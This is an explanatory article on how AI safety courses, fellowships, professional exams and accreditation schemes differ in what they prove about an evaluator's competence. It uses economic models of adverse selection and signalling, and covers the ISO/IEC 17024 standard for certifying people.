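# Quality assurance and accreditation of AI safety training and evaluator certification

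## What AI safety courses, certificates and accreditation each claim

AI safety training teaches people to find, measure and reduce the harm AI systems can cause. It ranges from free online discussion groups to paid professional exams, and its graduates look for work in AI companies, audit firms, charities and government. Part of that work is AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance includes audit, testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). An AI evaluator is a person or firm that tests or audits AI systems and reports on their behavior and risks.

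Clients who hire an evaluator often cannot judge the work themselves, so they rely on certificates, fellowships, examination results and the standing of firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the British AI assurance sector employed 12,500 people, and said that the quality of existing certifications was difficult to ascertain. Deciding who is fit to evaluate AI systems became pressing in 2026, when US laws began to call for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated bodies that assess AI systems against set criteria.

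### Four applicants and their documents

Suppose a hospital group wants to hire someone to test AI software before its doctors use it. Anna has a certificate from an online AI safety course. Ben has held a selective research fellowship. Carla has passed a professional exam in AI auditing, and David works at an accredited testing firm.

Anna took BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course. In each of its six units, she read and wrote for two to three hours, then joined about eight other people for a two-hour video discussion led by an expert. She now holds a certificate of completion, which shows that someone finished a course, with or without a test. BlueDot describes its certificates in the same terms, and its course page lists no examination. Only BlueDot vouches for the certificate. The hospital can infer that Anna spent 30 hours on the course and was introduced to the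 field's main ideas, but not whether she could test a model on her own.

Some courses also require a piece of work. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* ends with a four-week personal project, and participants earn their certificate by attending the earlier phase and submitting something from the project. They choose how much time to spend on it, so the certificate shows that they submitted work, but not how good it was.

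Ben spent twelve weeks at MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs researchers with mentors. Getting in was the hard part. MATS says applicants currently sit a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and those who advance in the empirical track may face a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then rank the people they want, often after their own interviews and work tests. The fellowship has no final examination. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their research at a symposium at the end.

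Ben's place is therefore mostly evidence of what he was like before he started. Experienced researchers thought him promising, which is useful to know, but a promising researcher isn't necessarily careful when testing hospital software. The hospital could ask whether he went on to the 6- or 12-month extension, which requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement. But MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for it, so an extension is weaker evidence than the original offer.

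Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is a credential from ISACA, the professional association for information-systems auditors. Candidates must already have either CISA, ISACA's main auditing credential, or both an accountancy or internal-audit qualification and a role in IT audit or advice. The examination has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes (ISACA, 2025). AI operations make up 46% of the examination, governance and risk 33%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%.

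Carla has passed the exam but is not yet certified. Certification of persons is a certification body's decision that an individual meets set competence requirements, usually for a limited period. A certification body is an organisation that examines people, firms or systems and issues certificates. Carla must still apply within five years, pay a US$50 processing fee and accept ISACA's code of ethics. She would then have to renew every three years through continuing education, with no second examination, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification* entry for the AAIA. If she completes all this, ISACA will vouch that she is an auditor with a recognised background who could answer questions about AI. Because the exam is multiple-choice, it does not let ISACA observe her auditing an AI system.

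David's accreditation belongs to his employer. Accreditation is a formal finding by an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, that a certification body, course provider or testing firm is competent and impartial within a stated scope. The hospital therefore knows that outsiders have examined the firm, but not how skilled David is at testing or whether he does any testing at all.

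It also needs to read the accreditation's scope. Aprio (2026), a US accounting and advisory firm, announced that ANAB had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing an organisation's use of AI. An employee of a firm with that scope may have reviewed many companies' AI policies and risk records but never tested a model.

### Registration, licences and some common confusions

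None of the four applicants has a licence to evaluate AI. A licence is legal permission, without which a person may not do the work. Registration is entry on an official list, which may or may not require proof of competence. Usage of these terms varies between countries and even between documents, so anyone who relies on such a title has to find out what the issuer checked. In its roadmap, for example, the UK government treats registration as the stricter check, in which a regulated industry authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against professional standards, and describes certification mainly as an opportunity to develop expertise.

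Providers also use these terms inconsistently. The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit, developed the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) with Northeastern University. Before the launch, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Be the First to Explore CSA’s AI Safety Certification* called it both a "certificate" and a "certification program". Credly's digital badge page, *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, credits holders with "advanced knowledge and applied skills" but gives the level as "Foundational", whereas an employer who sees only the word "Expert" on a CV would expect a higher level.

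ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are easy to confuse because some are issued to companies and others to people. Aprio certifies companies. PECB (2026), which certifies individuals, announced that on 18 August 2026 it became the first body to hold UKAS accreditation for personal certifications in the standard, as "lead implementer" and "lead auditor". TRECCERT, a competitor, claims the first such accreditation in the world, from ANAB. These are the companies' own claims, and both could be true because the accreditations come from different bodies. PECB's announcement makes one finding in the UK roadmap out of date, namely that in September 2025 officials knew of no AI assurance certification from a UKAS-accredited organisation. A lead auditor's certificate concerns that person's competence to audit management arrangements. It does not make their employer compliant with the standard or assess any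 AI product.

Accreditation of one certificate does not automatically cover others from the same organization. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, sells an Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. According to its candidate handbook (IAPP, 2025), ANAB accredits four of IAPP's privacy credentials but not the AIGP, although IAPP applies the same policies and procedures to it.

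### Programmes that donors pay for

BlueDot and MATS belong to a group of mostly grant-funded programmes that developed around research on the risks of advanced AI. Participants usually pay nothing, and MATS pays its fellows a $19,200 stipend. These programmes select people, teach them and help them find jobs. BlueDot, which has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million, says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for strong participants, introduce them to hiring managers and give small grants to those with a project in mind.

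ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the machine-learning engineering needed for safety research. Its ninth round ran in October and November 2026. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches aspiring researchers with mentors for remote, part-time projects lasting three months, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, and its participants form teams around projects that the organisers have chosen in advance.

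Few of these programmes test participants at the end, probably because the employers they mainly serve can judge them in other ways. The field is small, mentors know the people who are hiring, and employers can read a participant's finished project. BlueDot prepares people for ARENA and MATS, and ARENA lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone, so admission to the next programme works as an informal test of the one before. An employer outside the field, such as a hospital, has no mentor to call and may not know which programmes are hard to get into.

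### Credentials that candidates pay for

The other providers charge the candidate or the candidate's employer. I call them "commercial" because of how they raise money, not their legal form, since IAPP and the Cloud Security Alliance are both non-profits. Their product has to make sense to a stranger, and most sell an examination, often with a course.

ISACA offers credentials in AI audit, AI security management (AAISM) and AI risk (AAIR), and plans to add a certification in AI governance in early 2027 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). IAPP's AIGP certification is for people who oversee how an organisation develops and uses AI. It is valid for two years. According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page, holders must earn 20 continuing-education credits and pay a maintenance fee to keep it, though the fee is included in IAPP membership.

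EC-Council, best known for its Certified Ethical Hacker credential, launched the Certified AI Governance Auditor (CAIGA) on 20 November 2026. In its press release, EC-Council (2026) describes a course in which candidates audit a fictional company control by control, examining evidence and writing up findings. This is closer to an auditor's work than a reading list is, but the exam consists of scenario-based questions. EC-Council also mentions 11 ANAB-accredited credentials in the release but does not say that CAIGA is one of them.

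Smaller providers also train auditors. BABL AI, an audit firm, sells courses in auditing, and ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria and certifies individuals to apply them.

The table uses the providers' own pages except for the TAISE price, which comes from a local Cloud Security Alliance chapter that raffled the course and exam voucher on Meetup. The module count comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* page, and the AIGP study time comes from IAPP's *Certification FAQs*.

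| Provider and document | Length | Price | Examination | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Free | None listed | Researchers, engineers and early-career people with some technical grounding |
| MATS, fellowship | 12 weeks, full-time | Free, with a $19,200 stipend | Tests at entry; research plan and talk during the programme | Adults of any background who want to do research or build the field |
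| ISACA, AAIA | 150-minute exam | $459 for members (2025), plus $50 to apply | 90 multiple-choice questions | Holders of CISA or a comparable audit or accountancy title |
| IAPP, AIGP | 2.75-hour exam; at least 30 hours of study advised | $799, or $649 for members | 100 multiple-choice questions | People who manage AI governance |
| TRECCERT, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Online, on demand | €699 (introductory price €519) | Assessment, which accreditation for certifying persons requires | Auditors of organisations' AI management |
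| EC-Council, CAIGA | 40 hours | None in the launch announcement | 120 questions in four hours, open book, with a proctor | People with experience or a credential in audit, risk, privacy or security |
| Cloud Security Alliance, TAISE | 10 modules | $795 for course and exam | Final exam | People who build, manage or audit AI systems |

Price is a poor guide to what a document proves. The fellowship that screens its entrants most heavily pays them to attend. Candidates also may not pay the list price. EC-Council says on the page for its *Certified Responsible AI Governance & Ethics (CRAGE)*, CAIGA's sister credential, that it sets no minimum price for its exams because consumer laws in various countries prohibit price fixing.

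### Four places to check quality

A buyer can check what goes into a course, what learners can do at the end, what happens to them afterwards, and how well evaluators do their actual work. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a small Australian programme, illustrates how much of this a provider's own information usually covers. It ran on Saturdays for 14 weeks in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, and its organisers published a detailed account.

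A course's content is the easiest part to inspect. TARA used ARENA's curriculum with permission, so an outsider can see that participants covered neural networks, the inner workings of language models, and the design of evaluations. The organisers also said that they had left out reinforcement learning, a method of training models through reward. An accreditation body or a knowledgeable reader can compare such a syllabus with a competency framework, a published list of the knowledge and skills that a role requires at each level. When the UK government published its roadmap, it had not yet developed a framework for AI assurance, and it described the right mix of skills as unclear. Without an agreed framework, a reviewer can judge whether a course is coherent and up to date, but not easily whether it is sufficient.

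Finding out what a learner can do takes a test or a piece of work that someone judges. TARA's organisers asked participants every week how confident they were that they could explain the key concepts to a newcomer. The answers helped the organisers find the hard weeks of the course, but they are weak evidence of skill because people can feel sure of a topic they misunderstand. TARA also required a project and a presentation, and an employer can read the project and judge it. Carla's examination has the advantage that ISACA sets the questions and a proctor watches her answer them, but answering multiple-choice questions is different from auditing.

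The third check is for a provider to track its learners' later jobs. TARA's organisers reported that three participants had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. These figures record where people went, but not what would have happened to them, or to the jobs they took, without the programme. MATS in particular selects people who might have done well anyway.

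The hospital cares most about the evaluator's real work, and none of the four documents records it. Someone would have to compare the evaluator's past reports with faults that later came to light, or run proficiency testing, in which several testers are given the same item with a known or agreed answer and their results are compared. Even then, the results depend on more than skill. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, so a competent evaluator can be following a faulty method. Assurance providers also told the government that they often lack access to information about the systems they assess. A skilled evaluator can end up with a report with little in it if the client withholds training data or the model itself, so a fair comparison between evaluators has to account for what each was allowed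 to see.

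## How weak providers can crowd out serious ones

The hospital in the previous section cannot see how well its four applicants test AI software. If it also cannot tell a demanding course from an easy one, it will value certificates from both about equally, which favors providers that teach little over those that teach a lot. The result is what economists call adverse selection, in which good providers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and pay an average price.

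The economist George Akerlof worked out the idea using the example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). An owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, but a buyer doesn't, so both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them rather than accept that price. The cars left for sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

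### Courses sold at an average price

The same could happen with courses. To use invented figures, suppose a serious AI safety course costs its provider $3,000 per graduate and is worth $4,000 to the employer paying for it. A weak course costs $300 and is worth $500. Both are worth running, but the serious one creates $1,000 of value per graduate and the weak one only $200.

Employers know what share of courses is serious, but not which ones. Call that share q. The most they will pay is the average value:

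4,000q + 500(1 − q) = 500 + 3,500q

A serious provider covers its costs only if employers pay at least $3,000 per graduate, which requires the share of serious providers, q, to be at least 2,500/3,500, or about 71%. If half the providers are serious, employers pay $2,250 and every serious provider loses $750 per graduate. Once the serious providers have closed, employers realise that only weak courses remain and pay $500. The weak providers' profit per graduate also falls, from $1,950 to $200.

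A market that starts with more than 71% serious providers isn't safe either. With 80 serious and 20 weak providers of equal size, the price is $3,300, so a serious provider makes $300 per graduate and a weak one makes $3,000. Profits like that attract imitators, and the thirteenth new weak provider pushes the serious ones into loss. Existing serious providers are also tempted to cut quality, because one that quietly stops teaching properly saves $2,700 per graduate, while the market price, which depends on the average quality of all 100, falls by only $35. As Akerlof observed, the reward for good quality in such a market goes mainly to the whole group of sellers.

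In Akerlof's own example, trade stops altogether even though every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, who therefore refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at any other price.

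Real buyers can also rely on guarantees, brand names and licences, which Akerlof listed as ways to counter uncertainty about quality. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can stop buying from it. But this works slowly for AI evaluation, because a hospital might not discover for years that its evaluator missed a fault, and might never trace the mistake back to the evaluator's training course.

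### How strict an accreditor has to be

An accreditor that inspects courses could tell employers which ones are serious. It will make some mistakes, and we can calculate from the same figures how many it can make before weak providers crowd out serious ones.

Suppose half the providers are serious, the accreditor passes all of them, and every weak provider applies as well. If the accreditor passes 40% of the weak applicants, there are 40 weak accredited courses for every 100 serious ones. Serious courses then make up 100/140, or just over 71%, of the total, and serious providers break even. If the accreditor passes more than 40% of the weak applicants, serious providers lose money despite being accredited.

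Accreditation also costs money. If it adds $200 per graduate, a serious provider must charge $3,200, so at least 77% of accredited courses must be serious. The accreditor can then pass no more than about 30% of weak applicants.

| Share of providers that are serious | Weak applicants the accreditor can pass if accreditation is free | If it costs $200 per graduate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 44% |
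| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 25% | 13% | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 3% |

An accreditor that starts late therefore has a much harder job. If only one provider in ten is serious, the accreditor has to catch more than 95% of the weak ones.

Weak providers will keep applying as long as they have a fair chance of passing. At a pass rate of 30%, accreditation raises the price of a weak course from $500 to about $3,200, so applying gains a weak provider about $800 per graduate on average and costs $200. If a stricter accreditor passed only 10% of weak applicants and charged $400 per graduate whether or not the provider passed, a weak provider would expect to gain at most $350 and would not apply. A serious provider, certain to pass, could still afford the fee.

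### When a credential separates people

The same reasoning applies to a person who takes an examination. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can observe an applicant's credential but not how productive the applicant is. A credential separates competent people from incompetent ones only if earning it is worth the effort and expense for the competent but not for the incompetent.

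In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everybody else, so reaching y* raises any worker's pay by 1. Getting there costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive ones, who find studying easier, half as much. The less productive therefore stay out if y* is more than 1, while the more productive get the education if y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly, even though the education in this example makes nobody better at the job.

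An examination that is too easy doesn't separate experienced evaluators from novices. Suppose an AI evaluation certificate is worth $10,000 in extra pay over its lifetime, the fee is $800, and candidates value their time at $25 an hour. An experienced evaluator needs 40 hours of revision, for a total cost of $1,800. If a novice would need 600 hours, the cost is $15,800, so the novice won't take the exam and employers can rely on the certificate. But if a novice can pass after 60 hours of memorising definitions, the cost is only $2,300, and both will take it. Employers then can't tell them apart and have no reason to keep paying extra. Raising the fee does little to help, because both candidates pay the same amount.

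Standards for companies can have the same weakness. An AI auditor interviewed for *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". A client who sees only the certificate cannot tell how much the company did.

Spence also pointed out that a credential can be informative for some jobs and not others. A multiple-choice exam on AI governance may be easy for a good compliance officer and tedious for a gifted software tester. The hospital might use the results to choose someone to write its AI policy, but learn little from them about who could make a diagnostic model fail.

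Making an examination harder than necessary is wasteful. Suppose half of Spence's workers are in each group. Without a credential, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25. Both groups are worse off than without the credential. Sorting is worthwhile only if employers put the information to good use, for example by keeping an incompetent evaluator away from hospital software.

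### Crowding out where courses are free

Weak courses can draw applicants away from serious ones, even those like BlueDot, ARENA and MATS that charge participants nothing and so can't be undercut on price. If employers give a two-hour certificate the same credit as a 30-hour one, a busy applicant who mainly wants a line on a CV has good reason to take the short course. People who want to learn will still choose the longer one, but its organisers may feel pressure to shorten it.

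Funders face a similar choice. At the costs used above, $300,000 pays for 100 graduates of the serious course or 1,000 of the weak one, and a funder who judges programmes by the number of graduates will prefer the weak course. That may be sensible if employers have work for 1,000 beginners. But if there are only 100 jobs, employers would get $50,000 of value from hiring graduates of the weak course, compared with $400,000 from graduates of the serious one.

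Employers' trust is the hardest of these to protect because providers share it. A company that hires two disappointing people with AI safety certificates may start ignoring all such certificates, including those from courses that train people well. Each weak provider bears only a small part of that damage.

Grants can also protect a serious programme, because a funder who reads participants' projects and talks to their mentors may keep paying for good teaching that employers undervalue. But a weak programme can survive without employers' respect if its funder is satisfied with attendance figures. The effect of grants therefore depends largely on whether funders can judge quality better than the hospital can.

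### What people in AI assurance report

Whether buyers are this poorly informed is an empirical question. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, from two technology policy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), interviewed 15 auditors, model evaluators, standards specialists and people who train or certify others in AI governance.

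Nearly all the interviewees thought that some certification or accreditation would be useful. But Groves and colleagues warned that a credential does not help clients who cannot judge whether it is legitimate. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that the two were hard to tell apart. Clients would then need help choosing a certificate as well as an evaluator.

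Interviewees agreed less about who should issue the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. They broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal understanding and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about what one should be able to do in practice. Employers will find it hard to compare two certificates if the certifiers have different jobs in mind.

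Experienced evaluators may not want a certificate. One interviewee said that many people already doing the work had plenty of expertise and didn't need another certification. Groves and colleagues inferred that a certificate could come to signal that its holder lacks practical experience, but they did not count how many experienced evaluators hold one.

Economic theory gives that inference some support. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To showed in *Too Cool for School?* (2002) that when employers have other information about applicants, the best may skip a credential that middling applicants acquire to set themselves apart from the weakest. If an evaluator with ten respected audits leaves the certificate off her CV, people who know the field will take this as a sign of confidence, but the hospital, which has never heard of her audits, may think she lacks a qualification.

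Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2026) draws on interviews with people who run or work in assurance firms. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, so it has an interest in finding the current market inadequate. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". He added that a person's LinkedIn profile can sound impressive without showing whether that person has ever done any of the work.

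Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in every engagement she has to help the client define what a good result would be, because clear standards don't exist. A client who needs this help is poorly placed to judge whether the evaluator measured performance well.

These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. Groves and colleagues also interviewed Brown and the director of ForHumanity, whose organisations both certify auditors. In FE News' *What does Credible AI Competence Actually look like*, a business development manager at The AI Board, which awards AI qualifications, makes a similar complaint. He argues that employers cannot easily compare the certificates in a crowded market, but offers no data. Insiders probably know their clients well, but many would also gain from new demand for credentials. A survey in which hospital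 managers looked at several certificates and said what each one proved would be more convincing.

### What happened with online trust seals

Better measurements exist for the market in website trust seals, which sites bought in the 2000s to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had a seal with sites that did not.

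He needed to know how the sites really behaved, which visitors could not see. He got this information from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised as a member of its advisory board. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that came back. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on a virtual computer, and scanned them for spyware.

The study covered about half a million of the most visited sites. By SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. A visitor who knew these results should have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

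TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and its income came from the companies it certified, so refusing an applicant meant losing a fee. Edelman found reports of only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe's members appear to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These figures cover all members, whereas the 5.4% covers only heavily visited sites.) Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites then took advantage of it while the public was slow to notice. An AI certificate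 that launches with well-known experts among its holders could decline in the same way if the exam is easy.

TRUSTe's competitor BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy, about 1%, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Its careful checks were slow, and it built up a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. The strict certifier withdrew while the lax one carried on, which looks like crowding out, but Edelman did not test whether competition from TRUSTe caused the withdrawal.

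TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. That failure rate is hard to interpret without data on who applied. In the course example, where half the applicants are weak, an accreditor that rejected 12% of all applicants would pass 76% of the weak ones, nearly twice the share the market could withstand. If only 12% of applicants were weak, an accreditor with the same failure rate could have rejected all of them. AI certifiers' pass rates are ambiguous for the same reason.

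The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual renewal checks it advertised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to a settlement that included a $200,000 payment. The AAIA and AIGP also depend on periodic renewal, so an employer could reasonably ask how their issuers check the continuing education that holders report.

Edelman's results show that a lax certificate can attract untrustworthy applicants, but not that honest websites closed or that visitors abandoned them. The comparison with AI training is also imperfect, because a company that spreads spyware has a strong motive to look respectable, while most people who take an easy AI course are probably not trying to deceive anyone.

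Neither Groves and colleagues nor Fathom measured crowding out in AI safety training. To measure it, a study would have to test graduates' skills separately from their certificates. It would also have to track courses for several years, recording which ones closed, shortened their teaching or lost applicants, and whether weaker competitors were the reason. BlueDot's fundraising and ARENA's continued rounds give little sign that serious courses are declining, but new funding could be hiding the effect by letting weak and serious programmes grow together. The evidence supports the claim that clients struggle to judge AI credentials, but it is too thin to show that weak courses are already driving out serious ones.

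### When reputation already does the sorting

Employers inside the field can ask a mentor about an applicant's ability, so they may not need certificates. Kurlat and Scheuer (2019), in *Signaling to Experts*, extended Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. In their model, some able workers skip the credential, and the better-informed employers hire them. If AI safety works like this, a shortage of good certificates does little harm to the companies that know the field best.

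Fathom describes the same arrangement among evaluators. The field relies on reputation and personal networks, and a large company that wants an AI system evaluated calls one of a handful of recognised names. Fathom presents this as a problem because the arrangement can't expand to meet demand. It is also evidence that some buyers can avoid weak providers, at least while there are few evaluators to know about.

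A hospital that hires one evaluator every few years is in a worse position than an AI company. Akerlof noticed that well-known restaurant chains in the United States cluster along highways between cities. Travellers rely on the name because they don't know the area, while local people can usually find somewhere they like better. AI companies know evaluators the way local people know restaurants. The hospital never builds up that knowledge, and it may be choosing from the people whom better-informed employers passed over.

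Akerlof describes how a moneylender in an Indian village could lend safely because he knew his neighbours. An outsider who borrowed cheaply from a city bank and tried to compete with him would attract the borrowers he had refused. Because nobody else had this knowledge, the moneylender could charge very high interest. Similarly, a field that hires through its own networks can keep its standards high while shutting out able people who know nobody in it.

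Formal requirements can also shut out good providers. If accreditation costs a flat $20,000, an established course with 100 graduates pays $200 per graduate. A new course with 10 graduates pays $2,000 per graduate, twice the most that a serious provider in the earlier example could earn, and would close however good its teaching was. Even when accreditation is free, an accreditor can do harm by wrongly rejecting serious applicants. If half the providers are serious and it rejects one in five of them, the largest share of weak applicants it can pass without crowding out serious providers falls from 40% to 32%.

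The economist Hayne Leland made the classic version of this objection to licensing in 1979. Minimum standards can stop low-quality providers from driving out good ones, but a profession that sets its own standards may set them too high, since its members gain from having fewer competitors. Groves and colleagues found the same tension in AI assurance. Broad, simple requirements let more people in but are weaker evidence of what they can do, while requirements for real-world experience can prevent newcomers from gaining that experience.

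Under ISACA's entry rules, a machine-learning engineer who has spent five years finding faults in medical software cannot earn the AAIA without an audit or accountancy qualification. She can still do the work today because AI evaluation needs no licence. If hospitals began to require the AAIA, she would have to qualify as an auditor first, and they might turn away the applicant best able to test their software.

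## How certifying bodies and courses are accredited

A certifier that wants accreditation has to justify its entry rules to an outside body. ISACA, for instance, would have to show why an AI auditor first needs an audit or accountancy qualification. Accreditation could also help the hospital, which can't judge certificates itself, by leaving that to assessors with more time and expertise. How much it helps depends on what they examine.

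### From the certificate to the top of the chain

Suppose a fifth applicant, Elena, is a "PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor". PECB examined her and decided she met its requirements. UKAS assessed PECB, and accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate UKAS.

UKAS assessors study how PECB sets examinations and reaches decisions, and they watch some of this work, but they do not mark Elena's paper. According to PECB (2021), when it first gained UKAS accreditation, for information-security certificates, the UKAS team watched assessments and checked the staff's technical competence.

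The British government appoints UKAS as the national accreditation body, but UKAS operates independently and is not a regulator. It can withdraw PECB's accreditation but cannot stop an unaccredited company from selling AI certificates.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) is at the top of the accreditation chain. It took over from two older associations in January 2026. Its members evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations. UKAS and ANAB both take part, so a hospital in Ohio can give a UKAS-accredited certificate the same weight as an ANAB-accredited one, though it is not obliged to hire the holder.

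Each body in the chain judges the procedures of the one below, and only PECB judges Elena. The foreign assessors who visit UKAS check whether it assesses certifiers well. They don't sit PECB's examination or ask whether its questions would identify a good auditor.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

Accreditation bodies use an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024, to assess organizations that certify people. ISO (2025) circulated a full draft of the current edition in February 2025, and some details may have changed before publication.

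Under the draft, a certifier must analyse the job by listing the tasks it involves and the competence each one requires. For a person who tests hospital software, one task might be choosing patient records that resemble those of the hospital's patients, which requires statistics and some knowledge of medicine. Another might be explaining to doctors when to distrust the software. The certifier uses the list to set entry requirements, examination content and how often certification must be renewed. It must involve subject experts and give the groups concerned, such as employers and certified people, a fair say without letting any of them dominate.

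The certifier also needs a scheme, the rulebook for one type of certificate. The scheme describes the job, the competence it requires, how the certifier will assess candidates, and when the certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate. It also states the scope, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines as the specific jobs, roles or functions that a certified person can perform competently. The hospital should first ask for the scope of Elena's certificate, because "lead auditor" could describe several jobs.

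Many certifiers also sell courses, which gives them a reason to pass the candidates they train. ISO/IEC 17024 treats this as a threat to impartiality but doesn't forbid it. The final draft, from November 2025 and reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Conformity assessment*, bars a certifier from suggesting that its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, and from requiring that course when an equivalent exists elsewhere. Trainers may not examine their own students unless the certifier can show how it controls the conflict of interest. The February draft also bars anyone who trained or examined a candidate from making the final decision on certification.

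The examination can be written, oral, practical or based on observation. Different versions must be comparable in content and difficulty. The certifier needs evidence that its pass and fail decisions are sound, including its choice of cut score (the lowest passing mark). It must confirm each candidate's identity, keep out unauthorised aids and check the results for signs of cheating. Someone must supervise the examination in real time unless the certifier can show that other safeguards are enough.

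Candidates who fail can appeal. Someone who took no part in the original decision must decide the appeal or approve the outcome, and the certifier must publish a description of the process. Employers can also complain to the certifier, which must have a procedure for investigating complaints. If Elena audited the hospital carelessly, for example, the hospital could complain to PECB.

Surveillance means monitoring how certified people perform while their certificates are valid. It is the part of the standard closest to what the hospital cares about, but both drafts require surveillance methods only "if applicable". A scheme can therefore be accredited even if nobody checks certificate holders' work between renewals.

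Renewal is compulsory. In setting the interval, the certifier must consider how fast the technology is changing and how much harm an incompetent holder could do. Both are reasons to set short intervals for AI evaluators. The certifier must also consider several ways of confirming competence, including on-site assessment, interviews, work records, professional development and another examination, but it need not use them all. According to a note in the February draft, a holder's unsupported declaration is not an impartial assessment. This is relevant to credentials like the AAIA and AIGP, whose holders renew by reporting continuing education.

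The standard's final draft defines a valid assessment as one that measures what it is intended to measure "as defined by the certification scheme". If a scheme describes AI auditing as the review of policies and risk records, an examination on those subjects can be valid, and an accreditation body could approve it even if no certificate holder had ever tested a model.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

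ISO published the third edition of the standard in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition. The new edition adds and revises definitions, adopts wording that ISO uses across related standards, and sets requirements for certifiers that use AI. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* also mentions a new annex that explains how applications, examinations and certification are related.

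The AI requirements cover how a certifier uses AI in its own work, not what candidates know about AI. They apply to a certifier of welders that uses AI to mark examinations, but not to a certifier of AI auditors that uses no AI.

Suppose Carla sits an examination at home, and AI proctoring software flags her for repeatedly looking away from the screen. Under the final draft, a person must oversee the software, staff must be competent to use it, and experts in the subject must validate its results. The certifier must also keep monitoring the software and show that it is valid, reliable and fair. This might include showing that it does not flag people with an eye condition more often than others. If candidates communicate directly with an AI system, perhaps in an automated oral examination, the certifier must tell them and obtain their acknowledgement.

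The February draft would have required certifiers to publish how and how much they used AI, but the final draft has no such clause. An employer who wants to know whether AI wrote or marked an examination may have to ask the certifier.

Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, reports that ANAB has drawn attention to the use of AI in developing schemes, scoring, remote proctoring, and handling complaints and appeals. He expects assessors to ask for evidence about tools a certifier bought as well as those it built. Melconian runs a company that sells AI integration to certifiers, so he benefits if they find the new rules demanding.

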